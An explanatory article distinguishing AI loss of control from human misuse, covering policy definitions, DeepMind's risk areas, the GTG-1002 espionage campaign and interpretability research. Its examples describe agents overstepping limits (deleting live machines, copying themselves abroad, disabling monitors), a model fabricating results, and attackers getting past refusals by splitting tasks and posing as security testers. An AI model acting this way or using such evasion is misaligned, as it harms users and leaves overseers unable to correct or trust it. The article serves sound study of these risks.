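# Loss of control over AI as a risk distinct from human misuse

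## What "misuse" and "loss of control" mean

Many researchers, AI companies and governments separate two dangers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Misuse is harm that a person deliberately directs an AI system to do, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters or a spy has one search for holes in a rival's software. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Unlike misuse, it may have no culprit and can happen even if nobody wanted it. Laws and company policies now use both terms, but not always in the same sense, so whether an event counts depends on the wording.

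### How a model comes about, and who stands around it

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which nobody writes the rules that the software follows. A developer sets up a network of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called its "weight", and a large model has billions of them. The developer then runs huge amounts of text, images or sound through the network. With text, the model usually has to predict what comes next. When it gets this wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many times. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on. Afterwards the developer refines the model, for instance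 by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising the rest. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they cannot fully predict the behaviour that results.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. Developers build a system around it by adding software such as a chat window, filters and web access. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. If the added software lets the model make plans, keep notes, use tools and work through many steps with little human supervision, the system is an agent. An agent can log in to a website and cancel a subscription, whereas a chatbot would only explain how to do it.

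An AI system can involve several parties. The developer trains the model. The deployer uses it in a product or workplace, and is often a different company, as when a shop builds a customer-service assistant on another firm's model. The user gives the system tasks. A bystander did not choose to deal with the system, but it affects their account, job or computer. People other than the user can also misuse a system. For example, an outsider can hide instructions in a web page that an agent later reads, turning the agent against its user. Developers also run their newest systems inside their own companies, where the developer, deployer and user may be colleagues and outsiders see very little.

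An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend and misaligned if it does not. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. The difference matters when these groups want different things. For example, a system that keeps users scrolling because its developer wants it to is aligned with the developer, but perhaps not with anyone else.

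Capability is what a system is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it is able; neither implies the other. Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Nobody had intended such output, so the chatbot was misaligned in that respect, but a threat from a program that can only print text is less dangerous than the same threat from an agent with a password and a bank account. On their account, loss of control would require both sufficient capability and a harmful propensity, in a system that people have given access to things that matter.

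Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and intervene in time. It fails if any part is missing. A log that nobody reads provides no oversight, and neither does an off switch whose operator learns of a problem too late to stop it.

### Where loss of control sits among the risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself. Systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market or people becoming less able to think and decide for themselves, result from widespread use across society and the economy. Loss of control is listed under malfunctions, alongside "reliability challenges" such as invented facts and faulty code. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025),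 had already classed it as a malfunction.

Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, which some experts connect with human extinction, in the same chapter as AI systems making up facts. In both cases, the system does something nobody asked of it. They distinguish loss of control on the grounds that the system would need far greater capabilities than an ordinary faulty chatbot has, and would have to use them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight.

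The grouping is a convention, and others divide the risks differently. Google DeepMind, for example, uses four areas of risk. The term "systemic risk" can also mislead because its meaning varies. Under the European Union's AI Act, it means a risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, including loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for a group of risks that does not include loss of control.

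### Three definitions, word by word

Three wordings carry most weight in policy discussion.

- In the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, one or more systems end up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".
- In the 2026 edition they operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".
- In the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a companion to the AI Act, the risks are those "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

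The executive summary of the 2026 edition keeps the older phrase, "no clear path", which suggests that the two wordings were meant to be equivalent, but they differ. A path is clear if people know at the time how to regain control, even if doing so would be extremely costly. For example, if an AI system had spread over so many machines that only switching off every data centre in a region would stop it, the path would be clear but ruinous to follow. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, pointed out that the 2025 wording leaves it unclear whether such a case counts as loss of control. It does count under the 2026 wording.

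Because both editions say "anyone's", their definitions also exclude a stolen model that the thieves control. Its developer has lost control of it, but the thieves have not, and what they do with it for their own ends is misuse. The Code uses "humans" instead, which is less exact because it does not specify which humans must have lost the ability.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's definition in full, including a list of possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. The definition does not mention recovery. The word "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities meets the threshold, and "reliably" means that an ability that works most of the time may not be enough.

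A hypothetical case shows the differences. A retailer asks an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill and tells it to touch only disused test machines. On Monday morning, the agent starts deleting live machines too and cancels a paid alert service, because this also saves money. On Tuesday morning, an engineer notices and revokes the agent's password, which stops it. The staff take a week to rebuild the lost records.

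This is not loss of control under the 2025 wording. Nobody was steering the agent for a day, but there was a clear way to regain control, and the engineer did so at the first attempt. The 2026 wording gives the same answer, because the cost in that definition is that of regaining control, which here took a minute's work. Damage is not part of that cost, so the answer would be the same even if the deletions had bankrupted the retailer. Under the Code, the case arguably does count as loss of control, because the staff could shut the agent down but could not reliably direct it. They told it to leave the live machines alone, and it did not. Stix and colleagues find that the definitions also disagree about a real event, in which a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They think the Code's wording might even cover a model that cheats on a test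 to get a higher score.

Now suppose that before Tuesday the agent had copied itself to rented machines abroad. As long as nobody knows where the copies are, there is no clear path to regaining control, so the 2025 definition applies. If the hosting company finds and deletes them on Friday at little expense, then in hindsight the 2026 definition never applied.

Both the strict and the loose sense are reasonable. The loose sense suits a text that gives companies duties, such as the Code, because it helps catch trouble early, while the strict sense keeps everyday failures out of a survey of extreme risks. Other industries often use the loose sense. In aviation, for example, loss of control can simply mean that an aircraft deviates from its intended flight path, which a pilot may well correct. The danger is that people switch between the two senses. Stix and colleagues worry that a vague term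 will lead to false alarms over minor incidents, which will then discredit the serious concern.

They propose distinguishing degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four current definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic losses. A "deviation" causes some harm but less than about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a limit they adapted from a US threshold for national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The retailer example is a deviation, and the 2026 definition starts to apply somewhere in the bounded range.

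The scheme provides useful vocabulary, but the graph behind it is weaker than it looks. Its two axes are severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and Stix and colleagues used one economic estimate for both because they lacked better data. The graph therefore cannot show an event that is disastrous but over in a minute, or one that is mild but impossible to stop. Yet the retailer's case depends on the difference between how much harm was done and how hard it was to end.

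### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine control, for example by hiding its actions, disabling a monitor or copying itself out of reach. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the system doesn't resist it, perhaps because the system is usually right and checking it is slow, or because nobody is left who could do the work without it.

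Suppose a benefits office uses a system that drafts every decision, and one official approves 600 of them a day. The off switch works, but if the office long ago let go of the staff who could judge a claim unaided, using it would stop payments. Control might then be extremely costly to regain, so the 2026 wording could cover the case even though the system has done nothing to resist being shut down or corrected. The case is harder to place under the Code, because the official can arguably still direct the system or shut it down and merely does not do so.

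Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind. They cover situations like the benefits office partly under risks to human autonomy, which they class as systemic. Their three-way scheme therefore splits loss of control between two groups, and the chapter covers only part of the subject.

Both active and passive loss of control can be sudden or gradual. Barrett and colleagues rightly list speed as a separate question, since a system could actively undermine its overseers in small steps over years. The term "active" also doesn't imply that the system has a mind. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the other relevant capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that it is conscious.

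### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The worry is much older than deep learning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. Being able to stop a machine prevents a disaster only if someone knows in time that it must be stopped. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which patients with sound muscles fall because they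 cannot feel the position of their limbs. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the company's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from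 them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was still dismissive in later comments on another of Wiener's papers, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel's reply partly misses Wiener's point, because the bottle factory has no will and is a problem precisely because it does what its owner programmed it to do. Samuel's stronger point, that a machine's behaviour comes from what people put into it, fitted the software of 1960 better than it fits a model whose rules nobody specified. A defender could correctly answer that people put in the training data and the rewards too. But people can do that without knowing what they have put in, and Samuel's reassurance depended on their knowing.

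Wiener thought there was a real danger of computers someday getting the upper hand, but he was not predicting a revolt. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said some people were so bamboozled by the word "machine" that they did not realise what machines could and could not do.

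## What separates loss of control from misuse, and where the line blurs

Nobody in Wiener's bottle factory means any harm, and the business fails anyway. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorts the risks of advanced AI by asking who, if anyone, means harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how the laboratory hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean a system that can match the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

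- Misuse: a user intentionally has the system do harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it gives confident answers that survive checking although it "knows" they are wrong.
- Mistakes: the system does harm without knowing it. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
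- Structural risks: the harm comes from many people, organisations or systems acting on one another, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" has an unusually wide meaning here, so misalignment in this sense covers far more than loss of control. On this definition, a system knows the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason, so the reason must lie in the system or its training. A model that assesses loans is misaligned if some part of it marks down applicants from a minority, even if the model could never state this. A chatbot that jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral has only made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral.

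Loss of control is not one of the four headings because Shah and colleagues wanted each area to group harms that call for similar defences, so they avoided concrete topics such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. A break-in at a hospital's computers, for example, could call for different defences depending on its cause. If a criminal used a model to do it, the developer should have kept him away from the model's dangerous abilities. If the hospital's own AI agent did it unprompted, the hospital should have guarded against the agent itself, much as a bank guards against a dishonest clerk.

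Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual introduction, because no adversary is working against the precautions. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly supply. Shah and colleagues therefore divide loss of control between two categories. They put unintended active loss of control under misalignment, and gradual loss of control, in which AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, under structural risks.

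*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and acknowledges that these overlap and leave gaps. When an event has two drivers, the paper recommends using the defences from both areas. This is sensible for planning defences, but it makes the scheme a poor tool for counting incidents. The paper's definition of misuse also requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so it excludes a developer who uses its own system to harm the public. Extending the definition to cover developers would close this gap.

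### A test in two parts

If nobody wanted to use AI to hurt anyone, there would by definition be no misuse, but loss of control could still happen. A well-meaning developer can train a system that pursues something the developer never intended, and the system can put itself beyond human control. The retailer whose agent deleted live machines, for example, had only wanted to reduce its bill.

Now suppose that there are criminals again, but every system does what its instructor really wants. Following the letter of an order would not be enough, since that could ruin the system's owner, as in the bottle factory example. Such a system would never disable a monitor or copy itself abroad against its instructor's wishes, so active loss of control would happen only if the instructor wanted it. Misuse would not decrease, because a fraudster could still use an obedient system to commit fraud, and would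 probably be more successful.

Making both changes would not remove passive loss of control. Even if the official in the benefits office is conscientious and the system drafts exactly what the office asks for, the office has still lost the staff who could judge a claim without the system.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who cannot cook will go hungry after a great harvest. On this view, people can likewise lose control of what they care about through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The definition is so broad that, as the paper acknowledges, loss of control has been possible for a long time, and many of the paper's cases would not meet the strict definitions used in policy. But the benefits office example needs only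 the narrower point that people can lose control without a machine gaining it.

The test shows that the risks are logically independent, but not how often one occurs without the other. It also helps little early in an emergency, when a security team sees strange traffic on its network and does not yet know whether a person is behind it.

### Deterrence, arrest and accomplices

Societies already have ways to stop people from deliberately doing great harm. Shah and colleagues mention social norms, law, police, armed forces and intelligence services. These work partly by prevention, as when police intercept an attacker, and partly by deterrence, as when the threat of prison persuades someone not to try. Advanced AI could weaken both by giving more people expertise and helping them evade surveillance, though it may also help those doing the surveillance. But misuse still involves a person whom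 society can try to stop or deter.

The threat of prison cannot deter an AI system. People could threaten to delete or retrain it, but if it pursued a goal of its own, the threat might only give it a reason to hide what it was doing. The law can still apply to the people around the system, for instance by requiring a developer to test a model before release or making the company pay for the damage afterwards. The prospect of punishment can make developers more careful, but punishing them would not stop a system that was already out of control.

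Misuse and loss of control also differ in whether an arrest would end the harm. If a man is using an agent to empty bank accounts, arresting him and closing his access will normally stop the thefts. An arrest comes too late in some misuse cases, such as when someone has already released a pathogen. With active loss of control, there is no person whose arrest would stop the system. Arresting its engineers might make things worse, because they know the system best.

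Large crimes have usually needed helpers, who can refuse, talk or lose their nerve. Shah and colleagues point out that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on them. One person can use a car as a weapon today and may be able to use a fleet of cars in future. Loss of control does not require even one person who wants the harm, though an AI may still need people to carry it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect that an AGI without capable robots would act on the physical world through people or remote-controlled machines such as drones. Those people would not have to know what they were helping with.

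Investigators also have to look for misalignment and misuse in different places. Shah and colleagues locate the sources of misalignment in the system itself, so examining the model is in principle enough to find it, at least for the inputs examined. Examining a model can't reveal whether its next user intends to poison someone, so investigators looking for misuse have to know who is using the model and for what.

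### GTG-1002: misuse with very little human labour

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran on its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

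The operators entered the targets. They had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and they told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in to decide whether to move from scouting to attack, whether to use the stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

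This campaign is still clearly misuse, because it would not have happened if the operators had meant well. It would have gone better for them if Claude had done exactly what they wanted. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The difference between misuse and loss of control therefore can't be how much of the work a machine does. Here people chose the victims and could have stopped the campaign at any point, whereas no outside attacker was directing OpenAI's agents when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

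Anthropic could also intervene, and over ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But cutting off the attackers may not have ended all the harm, because there were signs that the group had already given other teams lasting access. Deterrence could in principle work on the operators, but state spies who stay in their own country have little to fear from foreign courts.

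Most of this account relies on Anthropic's own claims. The company sees only how people use its own models, and it published no evidence for its attribution to China. It also had a commercial interest in concluding that the same abilities make Claude valuable to defenders. The main facts are still plausible, and Anthropic had little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. The group was also not the only one. The online catalogue Malpedia tags a later Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), with 37 other labels of the same kind, though the labels don't indicate how serious those cases were.

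### Three mixed cases

Suppose a man with a grudge builds an agent to spread across the internet and resist removal, and releases it. The release is misuse. If it succeeds, loss of control follows, because neither he nor anyone else can recall the agent. Bengio allowed for such a case in 2025, noting that a system might undermine control because someone had designed it to do so. The case depends on the man's bad intentions, but an agent that obeyed him perfectly would not prevent it, because he wants an agent nobody can stop. This is why Shah and colleagues specify "unintended" active loss of control when they classify it under misalignment. Police could deter him beforehand, but arresting him afterwards would achieve little unless he had kept a secret way to stop the agent, in which case he never lost control. The case was still hypothetical in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety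 Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

Barrett and colleagues describe a pathway that looks similar but involves no malice. People deliberately put a highly capable model in charge of a critical system and then lose control of that system. They do not want the resulting harm, so this is not misuse.

In the second mixed case, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment, though the criminal may not be misusing the system at all, because the system is directing him. If he were arrested, the system might find another helper or deceive an honest person into doing the job. If the system had been obedient, there would have been no plan for him to join. The misalignment is therefore the deeper problem, but his involvement gives defenders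 a second chance, because good security might stop him even though the model's training failed.

Suppose a company skips a test to meet a launch date, and its agent then escapes supervision. This is not misuse, because nobody directed the agent to do harm. But "accident" seems to understate the company's fault, even if the company meant well. Contributors to a discussion under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* made this complaint ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One of them placed negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse, and thought the post's author believed that much of the danger, perhaps most of it, might come from such events.

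Legally, negligence falls between loss of control and misuse, because the threat of a lawsuit can make a careless company more careful, just as the threat of prison can deter a criminal. But once an agent has escaped, the company's negligence doesn't affect how hard the agent is to stop. A developer who knows that an agent is likely to escape and releases it anyway is closer in guilt to someone who misuses AI, but still hasn't directed the agent to do the harm.

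### Blame and the ability to intervene

One could argue that every loss of control is really a human failure, because somebody built the system and somebody released it. Samuel argued along similar lines in his 1960 reply to Wiener, tracing any apparent intentions of a machine back to its programmer.

The premise is often true, but blame and the ability to intervene are separate matters. A camper who leaves a fire burning may be entirely to blame for the forest fire that follows and still be unable to put it out. Conversely, the engineer who revoked the retailer's password could intervene in a problem she may not have been responsible for. Loss of control concerns whether anyone can still intervene, and how difficult that would be. The definitions in the *International AI Safety Report* apply whether or not anyone is to blame.

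Some of the confusion comes from the everyday use of the word "accident". In the forum discussion, Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. When the word is applied to a product, he said, it makes him ask why the makers did not deal with the problem. He agreed that in other contexts it suggests that nobody deserves blame. People can therefore describe a loss of control as unintended without excusing the company behind it.

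The objection is a useful warning that a company should not avoid responsibility by saying that the AI did it. But if officials treated every such case as human misuse, they would start by looking for a culprit, which can take years, while a system that is still running may have to be stopped within minutes.

### When obedience helps the wrong person

If obedience removes active loss of control but leaves misuse in place, making systems more obedient might increase misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it often does. They assume a stronger form of AGI than DeepMind does, one that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive capacity and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such a system might take over if it pursued the wrong goals, but if it pursued its operators' goals, they might use it to take over themselves.

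Simon Friederich made the simple version of the argument in 2023, reasoning that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this definition is not enough to establish the argument. A system that serves one group's goals gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside the group, so its members can use the system against outsiders. But if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders and the argument fails. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough for a tyrant to rely on it. They therefore see a possible trade-off that has to be checked for each technique, rather than an inescapable dilemma.

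Three techniques give people finer control over what an AI model does, and all of them work whether or not the person using them has good intentions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that people prefer. In constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead. In representation engineering, developers insert patterns into a model's internal activity, which can make it more honest or, just as readily, more dishonest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method also makes it easier to train harmful systems.

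How much this matters depends on who has access. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to jailbreak it by wording requests so that it ignores its safety training. Fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of new data) can cheaply overwrite that safety training, but it requires at least an interface that allows fine-tuning. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has unless the weights are public or stolen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat misuse by a system's designers as the most straightforward case, and add that a government or dictator could coerce the designers.

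Developers also use these techniques to make models refuse harmful requests, which should reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this acts as a counterweight, but they argue that users keep finding ways around refusals, and that a model without any training in helpfulness or honesty would be too unpredictable to be much use to a criminal. GTG-1002 offers some support for both sides. Claude's training against harmful behaviour forced the spies to disguise their purpose, and its fabrications slowed them down. A more truthful Claude would have been more useful to them, as it would be to legitimate users.

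The trade-off is sharper when developers choose between making an AI system corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals from outside, and giving it fixed goals. Safety researchers often want systems to be corrigible, but this may also let the wrong people redirect them. An AGI that pursued fixed goals of its own could resist misuse if those goals included doing so, and with its superior abilities it would probably succeed. It would also resist its developers if they had chosen the goals badly.

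A related distinction is between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals, while a dynamically aligned one adapts as those goals change. An operator whose long-term plan for seizing power may change needs dynamic alignment, and so does an operator who wants the system to stay useful and safe for years. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current techniques produce.

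They call their conclusion speculative and concede that they looked at only a few techniques in a fast-moving field. They do not recommend giving up on alignment, since even an unavoidable increase in misuse could be worth accepting if it came with a larger reduction in the risk of takeover. They also suggest that research on robustness might ease the conflict. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which would make jailbreaks harder without giving operators new ways to steer the model. AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned, might help too.

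The conflict is weaker outside the laboratory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect slower competition between developers, independent risk assessments and clearer liability to reduce one risk without increasing the other, and often to reduce both. This seems right, so the trade-off does not show that a society has to choose which risk to reduce, though it is a reason to examine each new technique for both.

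### The causes behind the last step

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, with accidents covering any harm from a system that behaved in unintended ways. Loss of control would have counted as an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, when the causes often lie much further back.

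Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as an example. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room for hesitation in a crisis. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

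Zwetsloot and Dafoe tested whether a risk had structural causes by imagining that one person had behaved differently. In a case of misuse that person is the criminal, and in an accident it is perhaps a careless engineer. If the causes are structural, the change would leave the risk about the same, because someone else in the same position would have faced the same pressures. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

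In 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, as might a regulator who prevented companies from competing by switching off brakes.

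The objection refutes the view that misuse and loss of control together cover the dangers of AI, but the two remain distinct. Uber's engineers did not direct the car to hit anyone, and it would be wrong to treat them as if they had. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a reason to examine what led to an event, whether it was misuse or loss of control. Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which uses much the same test to define structural risk.

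Nearly every harm has some structural cause, so the idea of structural risk stops being useful if taken too far. According to the follow-up essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a category of risks in which such causes are especially important would have vague boundaries and overlap with misuse and accidents.

Passive loss of control overlaps with structural risk when no single manager can reverse the loss of oversight. If only one benefits office has let its experts go, it can hire new ones. But if every office has done so because the budget assumes it, an office that hired experts would overspend, and the others would carry on as before.

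### Where concentration of power belongs

AI might also allow a few people to gain enormous power over everyone else. This is not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because somebody remains in control. The distinction may matter little to the people subject to that power. Chin and colleagues note that control is always relative to someone, so one group can have it while another has lost it. For example, a population ruled by a dictator with obedient AI systems has lost control of its future.

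A deliberate seizure of power is best classed as misuse, since people direct the AI systems to carry it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung class it that way whether the culprits are users or designers. DeepMind's definition fits less well, because a developer who seized power with its own model would not be acting against its own intent. Under the two-part test, such a seizure is clearly misuse, because it would not happen if everyone meant well and because obedient systems would make it easier.

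Power can also concentrate without anyone planning it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that AI may favour large companies and so lead to monopolies. Neither good intentions nor obedient systems would prevent this, so it belongs with the structural risks. Planned and unplanned concentration can combine, as when a company grows dominant through ordinary competition and its owner later decides to use that position against a government.

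Measures against other dangers can add to the problem. Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder for criminals to remove its safeguards, but it also leaves only a few people in control of the model. Publishing the weights spreads power and helps independent safety researchers, but it gives more people the chance to misuse the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the overall effect uncertain for now.

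Concentrated power also does not guarantee lasting control. A ruler who replaced soldiers and police with AI systems would no longer depend on people who might refuse his orders. But if the systems later stopped obeying him, he would have no soldiers or police to stop them.

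## Why no one fully understands how these systems decide

A ruler who replaced his police with AI systems could not be sure from examining them that they would keep obeying him, because even their developers cannot work out a trained model's reasons by inspecting its parts. Researchers call this opacity. Ordinary software is less opaque. If a delivery app offers customers the option to tip the driver, a programmer can find the lines of code responsible, because a person wrote them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared training a model to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, the soil and the trellis, but not where each branch goes.

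### What developers can inspect

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess mortgage applications. The model recommends rejecting a nurse who has never missed a payment, and her lawyer asks why.

The developer could start with the weights, which, together with the program that runs them, determine exactly what the model computes from any application. But no single weight stands for income or missed payments. Each one is used in a huge number of unrelated calculations, so the lawyer would learn nothing from a printout of them all.

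The activations are more specific. They are the numbers the model computes while turning one particular input into an answer, so they record what happened in the nurse's case, but they aren't labelled with what they represent. Anthropic's researchers found a few single units inside language models that matched a recognisable word or concept, though Amodei describes the vast majority as an incoherent mixture. The network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition.

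The developer can also test the model without looking inside it, by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes. If changing only the postcode turns the rejection into an approval, the postcode mattered in this case. That is useful evidence, and a lawyer can understand it. But there are too many possible applications to test them all, and the next applicant may differ in a way that nobody thought to test. Developers have the same problem with jailbreaks, which they can discover only by happening to try wording that works.

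Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In the nurse's case, this text might mention irregular overtime pay. It is the easiest record to read, and it may be correct. But the same process produces both the text and the recommendation, and the recommendation may depend on something the text leaves out. In some places, the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, and Amodei cites this as a case where opacity prevents AI models from being used at all.

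### Predicting, explaining, verifying and stopping

"Nobody understands AI" may mean that nobody can predict what a system will do, explain what it did, verify that its answer is right, or stop it. People can have any one of these abilities without the others. Arthur Samuel could expect his checkers program to beat him without foreseeing its moves. Investigators often explain crashes that nobody could have predicted. Anyone can verify a completed sudoku without knowing how the solver did it. An engineer can cut the power to a machine she does not understand. A firefighter who knows exactly how a forest fire spreads may still be unable to put it out.

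Opacity makes a system's decisions hard to explain. It also makes them harder to predict, because developers have to guess at future behaviour from past behaviour instead of working it out from the mechanism. It doesn't prevent people from verifying a result if they have an independent way to do so. It doesn't disable the off switch either, though it affects whether anyone uses it in time, which was Norbert Wiener's worry in 1960. Opacity mainly deprives people of warning. They can still control a completely opaque system, and they could lose control of one they understood very well.

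This opacity also makes the size of the danger hard to establish. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions, partly because nobody could catch a model forming such a plan. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and neither group could check its view by looking inside the models. Amodei sympathised with both.

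### Reading a model from the inside

Interpretability research examines the inside of a model to learn how it produces its outputs. Its early successes, between 2014 and 2020, were in models that recognise images. Researchers found a unit that responded to cars and traced how it worked. It combined the output of wheel-detecting units with other visual signals, and responded more strongly when the wheels were underneath.

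This approach was hard to apply to language models because of superposition. Researchers made progress with sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing that searches for combinations of units that together correspond to one concept. They call such a combination a feature. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for music genres that express discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent of the total. Researchers could also strengthen individual features. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

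The next step was to trace how features affect one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of these chains of features, called circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he bet that something like a medical scanner for AI would exist within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive before then, in 2026 or 2027.

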